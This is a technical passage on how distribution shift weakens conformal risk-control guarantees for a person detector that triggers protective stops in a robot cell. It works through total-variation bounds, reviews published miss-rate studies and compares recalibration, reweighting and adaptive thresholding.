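Researchers have mostly measured duplication between training and test images, where it inflates a detector's scores. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of data-centre hardware images, computes a 64-bit fingerprint for each image and groups images whose fingerprints differ from that of a common reference image by at most six bits. Under a random split, 75% of the test images have a group member in the training set, compared with none when each group is kept entirely in either the training set or the test set.

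Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, examined 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. A random split of these images puts neighbouring frames on both sides. They reduced this duplication by 98.5% by keeping each video, and any videos visually similar to it, on the same side. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) uses fixed cameras, as a robot cell would. On a split without shared scenes, its two detectors reached a precision of 55% and 49%, below some published results for similar tasks. The paper suggests that random splits may have inflated the published figures. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the other studies used different images.

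A team that has inherited a data split can check it for leakage by adding leaked images and measuring how much a leakage detector's scores rise. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) tested this by copying 10% and then 20% of leaked images into a split. The scores rose markedly on a clean split but never by more than 5% on one that already leaked, so a small rise is a warning sign.

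For the robot cell, calibrating on the first weeks of a recording and testing on the last ones is more informative, because the test can fail if conditions changed in between. If it passes, the plant has evidence about the kinds of change that occurred between those weeks, but none about a winter it has not yet recorded.

### How far a shift can raise the miss rate

The total-variation distance measures how different two distributions are. For a distribution P of calibration frames and a distribution Q of frames in operation, it is

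d_TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

An event is anything that may or may not be true of a frame, such as "the person is crouching". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the new product line raises the share of crouching people from 5% to 15% and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.1.

This distance limits how much the guarantee of conformal risk control can weaken. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and B, all the calibration frames come from P, and the new frame comes from Q, independently of them.

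1. If the new frame came from P, its expected loss at the calibrated threshold would be at most α.
2. At any fixed threshold, replacing P by Q changes the expected loss by at most B × d_TV(P, Q). Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove this for bounded losses in general.
3. The new frame is independent of the calibration set, so step 2 applies to whichever threshold the calibration produced.

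The expected loss in operation is therefore at most α + B × d_TV(P, Q). For a miss rate, B is 1, so each percentage point of total variation distance can raise the miss rate by up to one percentage point. A high-probability guarantee weakens in the same way, because it bounds the miss rate only under P.

The calibration frames may themselves come from changing conditions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, cover this case without any assumption about the joint distribution. Write Z for the whole sequence of *n* + 1 frames and Zⁱ for the same sequence after calibration frame *i* and the new frame have changed places. Conformal prediction then covers the true answer with probability at least

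1 − α − (1/(*n* + 1)) × Σ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), summed over *i* = 1 to *n*.

If the frames are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee. When the frames are independent, each of these distances is at most twice the distance between the distributions of frame *i* and the new frame. Farinhas and colleagues extend the bound to other losses, with the sum multiplied by B.

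The bound is nearly useless for raw video. Swapping a frame from the middle of a clip with one from next month leaves an obvious break in the clip, so each distance is close to 1. This is another reason to calibrate on separate passages.

In the original paper on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the extra risk, but they add up the distances for all calibration frames without dividing by the number of frames. With 999 independent frames, each at a distance of 1% from the new one, their bound is 999%, which is uninformative because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. The bound of Farinhas and colleagues gives about 2%, and the three-step argument above gives 1%. The first bound is so large because its proof replaces the calibration frames one by one with frames from the new conditions and adds up the extra risk from each replacement.

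### Why a strict limit makes small shifts decisive

Take a detector calibrated for a miss rate of 0.1% per person. For 99% of the time the cell operates as it did during calibration. In the other 1% it is in a condition that the calibration set never contained, and there the detector misses half of the people. If people enter equally often in both conditions, the overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.599%,

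about six times the limit. The distance between the calibration and operating distributions is 0.01, so the bound allows up to 1.1%. The miss rate would come very close to that if the detector missed everybody in the new condition.

In a plant that runs 4,000 hours a year, one per cent of the time is only 40 hours, or twenty minutes of low sun on each of 120 winter days. The next table applies the same condition to other limits, and its last column gives the time per year in the new condition that would double the permitted miss rate.

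| Miss-rate limit α, per person | Overall miss rate with 1% of time in the new condition | Multiple of the limit | Time per year that doubles the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 1.04 | 1,000 hours |
| 2% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 167 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 51 | 48 minutes |
| 0.0001% | 0.50% | 5,000 | 29 seconds |

At a limit of 10%, which is common in research papers, the new condition would be hard to notice. At 0.01% and below, almost all the misses come from the new condition, so collecting more frames under the old conditions and calibrating to a lower α would barely reduce the overall miss rate.

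A designer might try to allow for distribution shifts up to a chosen size ρ. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this for prediction sets, with total-variation distance as a special case, by moving the cut-off from the 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores to the 1 − α + ρ quantile. With α = 0.1% and ρ = 1%, the cut-off would have to sit at the 100.9% quantile, which does not exist. When ρ is larger than α, calibration scores alone cannot support the guarantee.

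These are worst cases, and the real damage may be far smaller. Knocking a camera sideways by a few pixels changes almost every image, so the distance between the old and new images may be close to 1 even though the detector works as well as before. Barber and colleagues therefore also state their bound in terms of the model's errors, which for a person detector would mean people's confidence scores. Changes that do not affect these scores then no longer count. Even this version can be too pessimistic because, as Xu and colleagues point out, total-variation distance does not reflect where two distributions of scores differ. If better lamps raised everyone's confidence score from 0.8 to 0.9, the distance would be 1, but at a threshold of 0.15 the detector would not miss any more people. Barber and colleagues add that without further assumptions nobody can predict whether a shift will raise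 or lower the error rate.

The designer also cannot calculate the distance using only the calibration set. A cell that will get low sun next winter and one that will not can produce the same frames in June, so no calculation on those frames can distinguish them. Farinhas and colleagues call the true distance typically unknown. Images from operation help only partly. Two sets of photographs normally have no image in common, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the distance impractical unless the probability densities are known. Looking for unfamiliar conditions by eye also requires a lot of data. A condition that affects 0.2% of passages could raise the miss rate to twice a limit of 0.1%, yet a random sample of 1,000 passages would not include it about 13.5% of the time. If staff do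 find a new condition, they still have to label people in images of it to learn what share the detector misses.

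## Measured miss rates when conditions change

The total-variation bound gives only the worst-case rise in misses. Measuring the actual rise requires calibrating a detector under one set of conditions, then counting its misses under another with the same threshold. There appears to be no published test of this kind for a person detector on a fixed factory camera. The closest experiments use road scenes, hospital scans, satellite images and everyday photographs, and in most of them the error rate rose well above its limit.

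### Road cameras in fog and at night

The experiment by Taylor and colleagues comes closest, because it limits missed objects in camera images. They left the detector YOLOv8x unchanged and used conformal risk control to set its threshold, with a limit of 20% on the share of objects missed per image. A detection matched an object only if it had the usual overlap and the same broad class (vehicle, two-wheeler or person). One of their two datasets, DAWN, provided 889 traffic photographs: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in blowing sand and 203 in snow. They randomly divided the images into calibration and test halves 200 times, keeping near-duplicates in the same half.

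A single threshold for all four kinds of weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and the miss rate there exceeded the limit in 98% of the 200 splits. The theorem covers only the whole mix of weather, so this does not contradict it, but a car that drives through fog all morning has the fog miss rate the whole time. If the miss rate over the whole mix was close to 20%, the other three conditions must have averaged about 18%. Sandireddy found the same pattern without any bad weather. With a 5% limit over all images of fire or smoke, the two detectors missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images that showed only smoke, and less than 1% of those that showed both.

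For the second dataset, BDD100K, Taylor and colleagues sorted 8,090 road images into seven groups by weather and time of day. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. The calibration set contained no night images, much as a plant's would contain no winter images if it calibrated in June and operated in December. Day and night images differ so much that the total-variation distance between them is probably close to 1, in which case the theoretical bound would allow a miss rate of 100%. The measured miss rate was 8 to 16 percentage points above the 20% limit, or 1.4 to 1.8 times that limit. We can't tell from this experiment whether a miss rate limited to 2% would rise by a similar factor or by a similar number of points. Taylor and colleagues could not have tested a 2% limit, because the detector produced no matching box for more than a tenth of the objects.

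Calibrating separately for each condition brought the miss rate back within 20%, but the number of false alarms varied widely. On DAWN, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in each kind of weather and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night on BDD100K, it raised 43 to 117 per image, too many for a robot arm that stops at every detection to be usable. This approach also requires identifying the current condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog. A factory could at least use a clock or a light sensor to tell day from night.

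Their newer method, which estimates the probability that each box is a real object, had a similar problem in fog. They fitted it on 21,831 BDD100K training images, and its probabilities were off by only 0.11 percentage points on average on other images from that dataset. In DAWN's fog images, about 17% of the boxes it gave a probability near 9.1% were real. A user who accepts ten false alarms per avoided miss would set the cut-off at 9.1%, so the system would discard boxes just below that, although about one in six was real.

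Unlike these road cameras, a camera above a robot cell doesn't move and is usually in a lit hall. Workers a few metres away fill more of the image than distant cars do. The published miss rates also combine people with vehicles. Night driving may resemble a hall with failed lamps, and fog may resemble steam or a dirty lens. The miss rate would probably rise less in a well-lit cell, but this hasn't been measured.

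### A test with three outcomes

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, propose an "applicability test" for whether a threshold still works in a new condition. They study the detection of cars by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The system rejects a box if its uncertainty is above the threshold. Patel and Jung limit wrong boxes among those the system accepts, but they don't limit missed cars. A stricter threshold removes wrong boxes but also loses more real cars, and they write that a safety argument would need a second target for missed objects. The applicability test would work for that target too.

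1. Select a threshold on data from one condition, such as clear weather. Patel and Jung use Learn then Test with an error probability of 5%.
2. Apply the same threshold to separate data from another condition, such as rain.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the error rate in the new condition.
4. The target is "applicable" if the whole interval is at or below the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" if the limit falls inside the interval.

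For the robot cell, a designer could take a threshold calibrated in summer for a 2% miss rate and test it on one frame from each of 200 independent winter passages. The table uses exact binomial intervals.

| Misses in 200 winter passages | 95% interval for the miss rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 1.8% | applicable |
| 5 | 0.8% to 5.7% | not determined |
| 12 | 3.1% to 10.2% | not applicable |

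Five misses give a measured miss rate of 2.5%, which is above the limit, but they don't establish whether the true rate is also above it. If a plant treated every result other than "not applicable" as a pass, it would keep using a threshold that may miss one in twenty workers in winter.

Patel and Jung applied the test to two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, with four separately trained networks for each. They moved thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, in both directions. Before computing any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added 5% and 10% as exploratory limits. There were 240 outcomes at the 1%, 5% and 10% limits across all transfers, two measures of uncertainty and five random splits of the data.

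When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent observation, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decided, as either "applicable" or "not applicable". But the annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided, all as "applicable" at the loosest limit of 10%. They regard the count by sequence as the valid one, and by that count the data hardly show whether any threshold still applies when conditions change.

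At limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, they could not select a threshold even by counting frames instead of sequences. As calculated earlier, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 observations without an error, more than any condition had. A limit of 1% requires 299 sequences to select the threshold and another 368 to test it. The test requires more because it divides the 5% error probability between the two ends of the interval. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, of which 24 show rain in daylight, and the KITTI set has 45.

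A robot cell can collect observations faster. At five passages an hour over an eight-hour shift, it collects 368 passages in a little over nine working days. A condition that lasts only twenty minutes a day, such as low sun through the loading door, gives fewer than two passages a day, so the same test takes about 220 days on which the condition occurs. If the plant has 120 such days a year, the test takes most of two winters, and the detector passes only if it misses no one in the whole sample.

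The results by frame are still useful as hints. At the 10% limit, thresholds transferred to rain or to distant cars failed for at least one measure of uncertainty in at least four of the five divisions, while transfers in the opposite direction always passed. At the 1% limit, only one of the transfers between datasets failed in all five divisions. The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit on wrong boxes accepted at most 29% of the correct ones, so a vehicle using them would have ignored most of the cars its detector had found.

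### A separation score that did not fall in rain

Developers often summarise such a system by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this study, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the boxes rank by uncertainty, so it need not fall when a threshold stops working.

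For one measure of uncertainty, the average share of wrong boxes among the accepted ones rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, above the limit of 10%. The measure's AUROC, which describes how well it separates correct boxes from wrong ones, rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. Patel and Jung point out that wrong boxes had become more common in rain, rising from 33% to 42% of all boxes. The AUROC does not depend on how many boxes of each kind there are, so it does not reflect this change.

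The figures fit this explanation well. In clear weather, 12% of all accepted boxes were wrong, or about 14 for every 100 correct ones. Before any rejection, the ratio of wrong to correct boxes rose from 0.49 in clear weather to 0.72 in rain, a factor of almost 1.5. If the threshold still rejects the same share of wrong boxes and the same share of correct ones, it accepts about 20 wrong boxes for every 100 correct ones in rain. Wrong boxes then make up 17% of those accepted, the same as the measured share. The average per frame rose more steeply because the wrong boxes were also spread differently over the frames. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in place and traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

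A change in conditions could raise a miss rate by shifting the scores of all boxes, whereas more wrong boxes alone would not, because a coat on a hook doesn't lower the score of the worker beside it. Patel and Jung measured such a shift when they moved a threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. The AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but the uncertainty values of all boxes were lower, so the same threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes instead of 8%. Likewise, if dim light lowered the confidence of every box in a robot cell by 0.1, the order of the boxes and the AUROC would stay the same, but more workers would fall below the threshold. A plant therefore can't replace a count of misses with a check on how well the scores separate workers from other objects.

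### Missed organs and missed floodwater

Two studies outside object detection limit misses directly. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) set thresholds for a network that outlines organs in CT scans. They used up to 236 scans from the AMOS collection to set a threshold for each of 12 organs, so that, with 90% confidence, the network would miss at most 10% of the organ's volume on average. Over repeated splits of the AMOS scans, each organ met this limit in at least 95% of the splits. When they applied the same thresholds to 163 scans from another collection, RAOS, the average miss exceeded the limit for 7 of the 12 organs.

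| Organ | Share missed on AMOS | Share missed on RAOS |
|---|---|---|
| Duodenum | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Gallbladder | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| Right kidney | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Spleen | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| Liver | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Adrenal glands | 0% | 0% |

The perfect result for the adrenal glands is not useful, because a threshold of zero made the network mark the entire scan. Only the bladder, liver and stomach stayed within the limit with a usable threshold.

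Many patients in RAOS have had organs partly or fully removed, but this does not seem to explain the higher miss rate. The average share missed was 11.1% in patients without such operations, 11.1% after partial removals and 12.2% after full ones. Adhikary and colleagues could not identify the cause because the data lack details of the scanners and imaging protocols. A factory might similarly see its miss rate rise and find no change in the maintenance log to explain it.

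Smaller calibration sets made the transfer look better. With only 59 AMOS scans, the typical number of organs above the limit fell from seven to two at a 10% limit and from six to none at a 5% limit. The method leaves a wider margin when the sample is small, which lowers the thresholds. At the 5% limit, eight of the twelve thresholds were so low that they marked practically everything. A person detector calibrated on few passages might likewise keep its miss rate through a change of season only because the arm was stopping all the time. Any claim that a threshold still works after such a change must therefore include the number of needless stops.

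Recalibrating with 25 RAOS scans restored the high-probability guarantee for six organs, with reasonably few false markings. Conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15 scans to keep the average miss rate below 10%. Even with 25 scans, it left a few organs almost entirely unmarked, and up to 17.4% of individual scans, depending on the organ, still had miss rates above 10%. All these scans came from one site, so the results are probably optimistic.

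Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, tested flood maps made from satellite radar. They trained and calibrated on past floods, limited the share of labelled water missed per image to 10%, and tested on a flood that neither step had used. Two of the ten floods exceeded the limit, with 17.3% missed in Somalia and 19.9% in Nigeria, where only four images were available. The other eight met the limit only because calibration had set the threshold to zero, which made the maps useless because they marked everything as water, 4 to 22 times the true area.

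The change in environment can explain at most the two failures, because the other eight thresholds reached zero during calibration, before the network processed any images from the new flood. Labels from the new flood rarely helped. With 20 labelled images, only 8% of attempts gave a threshold that was above zero and met the miss-rate limit.

Both studies set a threshold in one place and use it in another. This is more like a manufacturer shipping one threshold to many plants than a single camera whose surroundings slowly change.

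### Earlier tests on everyday photographs

Kasa and Taylor (Graham Taylor, not the Nicholas Taylor of the road-camera study) ran the first large test of this kind in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023). They calibrated image classifiers on half of the ImageNet validation set, so that the set of classes predicted for an image would contain the right one 90% of the time, and then used the same cut-off on other image collections. One of these, ImageNet-V2, consists of 10,000 new photographs whose collectors followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Even there, the simplest conformal method left out the right class about 19% of the time instead of 10%. On drawings and other artistic renderings, it left out the right class 42% to 50% of the time.

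In one of their results, with a target of 99%, the error on ImageNet-V2 was about 3% instead of 1%. The increase was smaller in percentage points than at the 90% target, but the error roughly tripled, whereas at 90% it had not quite doubled. This is a single comparison on one type of network, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that shifts matter more as the limit gets stricter.

Kasa and Taylor also degraded the photographs artificially, in five steps. Some of these changes resemble what happens to a fixed camera's images when lamps change or dirt builds up on the lens. The table gives the share of images whose true class was left out, for an older network (ResNet-50) and a newer, stronger one (ViT-B). The limit on this share was 10%.

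| Change to the image | ResNet-50, mildest step | ResNet-50, strongest step | ViT-B, mildest step | ViT-B, strongest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 12.9% | 24.4% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Contrast | 19.2% | 92.7% | 14.7% | 72.0% |
| Motion blur | 19.1% | 75.5% | 14.8% | 45.8% |

Both networks exceeded the limit at the mildest step of every change, although the stronger one exceeded it by less. Choosing among a thousand classes is harder than detecting a person, so the sizes of these errors probably don't carry over to a robot cell. The difference between the rows may be more useful, because a change in brightness caused far fewer errors than a loss of contrast. This suggests that a dirty lens is a greater concern for a plant than a brighter lamp.

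Some conformal methods kept their coverage on shifted images by returning much larger sets. On ImageNet-V2, one combination reached 90% coverage with an average of 133 classes per image. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found the same trade-off with newer models. The method that kept its coverage included many more classes, and the one designed to keep sets small lost coverage. A person detector with a fixed threshold cannot automatically compensate in this way.

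The iWildCam dataset contains photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras. Researchers calibrate on some cameras and test on others, which differ in light, background and viewing angle. The method in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* reached its 90% coverage target on unseen cameras by explicitly allowing for the shift, with prediction sets that contained about 7 of the 182 classes. However, the task was to name the animal, so an animal that the camera failed to detect would not count as an error.

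### Evidence from factories and warehouses

*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) applies conformal risk control to industrial images, but to limit errors in marking surface defects on products rather than in detecting people. The studies of people in industrial settings measure ordinary detection quality and provide no guarantee to test.

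Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed comparison in *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics*. They recorded more than 55 hours in warehouses and labelled two difficult sequences from a food factory, three minutes in total. In the first, the sensors stood still in a busy open area where people pushed carts, sat and knelt. In the second, a robot drove through a narrow storage room with one or two people. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines misses and false alarms over all possible thresholds. The best score is 100%.

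A detector that combines colour images with measured depth reached 93.5% over both sequences. It was trained on everyday photographs and computer-generated scenes, with no images from the site. The best LiDAR detector trained on road data reached 86.0%, which rose to 93.9% after training on recordings from the warehouse. An older LiDAR method fell from 77.1% in the open area to 12.6% in the storage room, because it first groups nearby points into objects and could not separate people from the walls and shelves. Both rooms were on the same site, so a detector that passes its test in one part of a factory may still fail in another.

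These results are encouraging for cameras, but they can't be converted into miss rates. Another LiDAR detector's average precision dropped from 87.8% to 67.0% between the same two rooms. Linder and colleagues attribute this to extra false alarms, and the detector still found most people. A detector could also miss more people at a fixed threshold with little change in average precision. The test also excluded people who were heavily hidden from the LiDAR, whom a protective stop must not miss.

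Two other studies report weak results in new or varied surroundings. In *TrajGATFormer* (2025), a detector for workers in off-site construction found 99.4% of them on its own data but had difficulty in drastically different environments. The paper gives lighting, recording equipment and camera position as likely reasons. In *A Low-Cost Real-Time Framework for Industrial Action Recognition Using Foundation Models* (2024), a detector trained on images from three production lines found only 55.9% of the labelled objects on one of those lines, even though an overlap of 0.3 was enough to count as a match. The paper attributes this to over-fitting, meaning the model had learned its training images too closely.

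Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) tested the arrangement most like the robot cell in *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*. They mounted a LiDAR on an indoor crane, 2.94 metres above the floor. They took detectors trained on road data, adapted them using 29 labelled recordings of three people, and tested them on 76 recordings of ten others. The best average precision was 0.97 for people within one metre of the point below the sensor and 0.84 within five metres. The test shows that a detector adapted with very little data can recognise new people, but the workspace and sensor were the same in the adaptation and test recordings.

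## Whether the guarantee can be restored during operation

Plant operators who expect conditions to change can protect the miss rate by calibrating separately for each condition, reweighting the old calibration images, leaving a margin for the worst change they consider possible, or continually adjusting the threshold while the robot runs. They can also stop the robot when the images start to look different. All of these methods require some knowledge of the new conditions, and most require labelled images that include the people the detector missed.

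### Calibrating for each site and condition

The plant can calibrate on images from the cell and repeat this after every known change, such as a new camera mount. If there are 40 passages a working day and staff label one frame from each, they will have the 49 frames needed to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 2% in little more than a day, and the 999 needed for a limit of 0.1% after 25 working days. The guarantee for the new threshold covers only the conditions of those days, so it does not extend to the following winter.

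Recurring conditions, such as low sun, can each have their own threshold. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) applies the group-by-group calibration described earlier to general losses. Each condition *k* has its own risk limit αₖ and *n*ₖ calibration frames, and the expected loss on the next frame from that condition is at most αₖ.

As with the ordinary rule, too few frames (*n*ₖ + 1 below B/αₖ) force the most cautious threshold. Aldirawi and Guo show that any rule with the same guarantee has this limitation. Suppose another rule chose a less cautious threshold after *m* frames without a miss. If *m* easy frames are shuffled with one containing a person whom only the most cautious threshold finds, the difficult frame comes last with probability 1/(*m* + 1), and the rule misses that person. Its expected miss rate is therefore at least 1/(*m* + 1), which exceeds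 α whenever *m* + 1 is below 1/α. Frames from other conditions might help, but only if the designer assumes something about how the conditions are related.

Fewer than two passages happen in low sun on each day it occurs. The plant would therefore need about 30 such days to collect 49 of these passages, and 600 days, or five winters, to collect 999.

Conditions can also occur together. Low sun, winter jackets and steam, each present or absent, make eight combinations, some of which may occur only a few times a year. For overlapping groups, Aldirawi and Guo calibrate one threshold on all frames with low sun, another on all frames with winter jackets, and so on, and keep every box that any applicable threshold would keep. Each group's miss rate then stays within its limit, but there is no separate guarantee for people in winter jackets in low sun.

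A threshold for each condition is useful only if the controller can identify the current condition. The weather estimators of Taylor and colleagues failed to isolate fog, and Patel and Jung point out that the permitted risk has to include the errors of a rain signal. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people in low sun with the low-sun threshold and 30% with the normal one, and a light sensor fails to detect low sun one time in ten. The miss rate in low sun is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. Recalibrating the low-sun threshold cannot reduce this to 2%, because the sensor's errors alone contribute 3 percentage points.

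Patel and Jung's alternative is a single threshold that has passed the test in every condition, so it requires no signal at run time. It also protects against a change in how often the conditions occur, because the overall miss rate is an average of the rates in the separate conditions and cannot exceed the highest of them. This seems the better choice for the robot cell, provided that the plant can tolerate the false alarms of its hardest condition all year. The threshold doesn't protect against a condition missing from the list.

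### Weighting the calibration images

If the kinds of people and scenes stay the same and only their proportions change, the plant can keep its old calibration images and reweight them, as Tibshirani and co-authors proposed in 2019. Each image is weighted in proportion to its likelihood ratio, its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones.

In the earlier example, a new product line raised the share of crouching people from 5% to 15%. Each crouching person in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.15/0.05 = 3, and everyone else gets 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The calculation also counts the next person as a miss, with their own weight. The controller cannot determine in advance whether that person will be crouching, so the designer uses the larger weight, 3. The table assumes 1,000 calibration people and a limit of 2%.

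| Threshold | Missed among 50 crouching | Missed among 950 others | Ordinary rule | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15 | 4 | 20/1,001 = 2.0% | 51.6/1,003 = 5.1% |
| 0.08 | 5 | 2 | 8/1,001 = 0.8% | 19.8/1,003 = 2.0% |

The ordinary rule accepts a threshold of 0.15, at which the detector would miss almost 5% of people on the new line. The weighted rule rejects it and accepts 0.08.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the designer must rule out concept shift and also know the likelihood ratio or estimate it very accurately. A supervisor could estimate the share of crouching people from a few days of video. For a change of light or a dirty lens, however, the designer would have to compare the probabilities of entire images, which nobody knows. Barber and colleagues add that the method offers no guarantee if the plant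 applies weights when conditions have not changed.

Weighting also cannot replace missing examples. Suppose one of the 1,000 people in the calibration set wears a hood, but 60% of people do in winter. This one person gets a weight of 600, and so does the next person with a hood. Even if the detector missed nobody in the calibration set, the weighted rule would give 600/1,600, or 37.5%. A limit of 2% is attainable only if the calibration set has at least 30 people with hoods. If it has none, the likelihood ratio is infinite and no threshold qualifies. A program that estimates the weights from a few image features, or caps the large ones, may still output a normal-looking threshold that is based only on people without hoods.

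Barber and colleagues use weights that the designer fixes in advance, which do not require a likelihood ratio. The most recent example might get a weight ρ slightly below 1, the one before it ρ², and so on. The coverage lost is then at most

Σ wᵢ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of example *i* and the distances are those in their unweighted bound. If recent passages resemble the next one more closely than old passages do, this bound is smaller than the unweighted one. The method also keeps the full guarantee if the data are exchangeable after all. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

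Old examples then count for little, which limits how strict the guarantee can be. With ρ = 0.99, their weights add up to at most 99. The next person has weight 1 and so makes up at least 1/100 of the total, which means the rule cannot meet a limit below 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires ρ to be at least 0.999. The rule then relies mainly on the last 1,000 or so passages, about 25 working days, and would react slowly if everyone started wearing new jackets on the same Monday. The plant must also keep labelling, and it still doesn't know the distances in the bound, which is why Taylor and colleagues call such weights heuristics.

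*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* avoids the labelling by learning the weights from unlabelled images of the new conditions. A classifier can score every possible class, so the scores of all classes together limit the score of the true one, even when the true class is unknown. The method chooses weights that make the resulting bound on lost coverage small. A person detector cannot score every possible answer, because a person without a candidate box has no score. The main bound also averages the loss over all values of α between 0 and 1, so the guarantee could fail completely for every α below 0.1% and raise the average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

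### Leaving a margin for the worst shift

It may be possible to bound how much a plant's conditions will change without knowing how they will change. If the total-variation distance is at most ρ, and ρ is smaller than α, the designer can calibrate for α − ρ instead of α, as shown earlier. Gibbs and Candès describe a method by Cauchois and co-authors that finds a suitable stricter limit for a wider family of distance measures.

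Optimal transport provides another measure of distance, one that accounts for how far the scores move. Xu and colleagues prove that the coverage lost is at most √(2LW). Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores, the average distance by which the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, and L is the highest density of the old scores. Suppose that slightly dimmer light lowers the detector's confidence for every person by 0.01, so that W is 0.01. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, L is at least 1, so the bound on the rise in the miss rate is at least 14 percentage points. The bound can guarantee a rise of no more than 0.1 percentage points only if the scores move by at most half a millionth on average. It may be useful for comparing methods, but it is far too loose for a protective stop.

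Xu and colleagues also train models to make this distance small. On six regression datasets, they reduced the lost coverage to 3.2 percentage points, with prediction sets on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. That loss is still larger than the entire 2% limit. Their approach also assumes that the new conditions are a mixture of conditions already in the training data.

A designer can reduce the margin by guarding against fewer kinds of change. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) gives a guarantee for a set of shifts described by features of the image, such as membership in overlapping groups. The guarantee would cover an increase in crouching people if crouching is one of the features, but not a condition that never appears in the calibration images.

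In all these methods, the designer has to choose the size of the permitted shift. Gibbs and Candès note that the worst-case approach has no data from which to estimate it, and a guess can be badly wrong. In *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder*, Mohamed, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) tested hand-picked margins on models that find the start and end of an event in a video. Six fixed margins around the predicted interval gave coverage between 9.6% and 100%. A margin that was adequate on one dataset gave coverage more than 30 percentage points below its target on another.

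### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

Gibbs and Candès drop all assumptions about how conditions change and correct the threshold after each error. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps the target α fixed but sets the threshold from a working limit α(t), which it updates after every example:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

For a person detector, err(t) is 1 if the detector missed the person in frame *t* and 0 if it found them. The step size γ scales each adjustment to the working limit. A miss lowers the limit by γ(1 − α), which lowers the threshold, so the detector reports people at lower confidence scores. A detection raises the limit by the much smaller amount γα.

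After T frames, the share of misses satisfies

|(1/T) Σ err(t) − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof does not require exchangeability. If the working limit falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer and cannot make an error, so the limit rises again. If the limit exceeds 1, the method returns no answer and makes an error, so the limit falls. The limit therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its net change equals γ times the sum of the differences α − err(t), so that sum stays bounded, and dividing it by T gives the result.

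Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. The error rate over two-year windows stayed close to 10%, even through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed limit failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The correct answer was available from the market every day, so nobody had to label the data.

A protective stop needs a stricter limit. With α = α(1) = 0.001 and the same γ, the right side of the bound is 1.004/(0.005 T), which falls to 0.001 when T reaches 200,800. The plant therefore needs about 200,000 labelled frames with people in them before the theorem guarantees an average miss rate within 0.001 of the target. Even then, the miss rate over those frames could still be 0.2%, twice the limit. Labelling the frames at ten seconds each takes about 560 hours. At one frame per passage, collecting them takes 5,020 working days, or about twenty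 years. With a smaller step of γ = 0.001, the plant needs a million frames.

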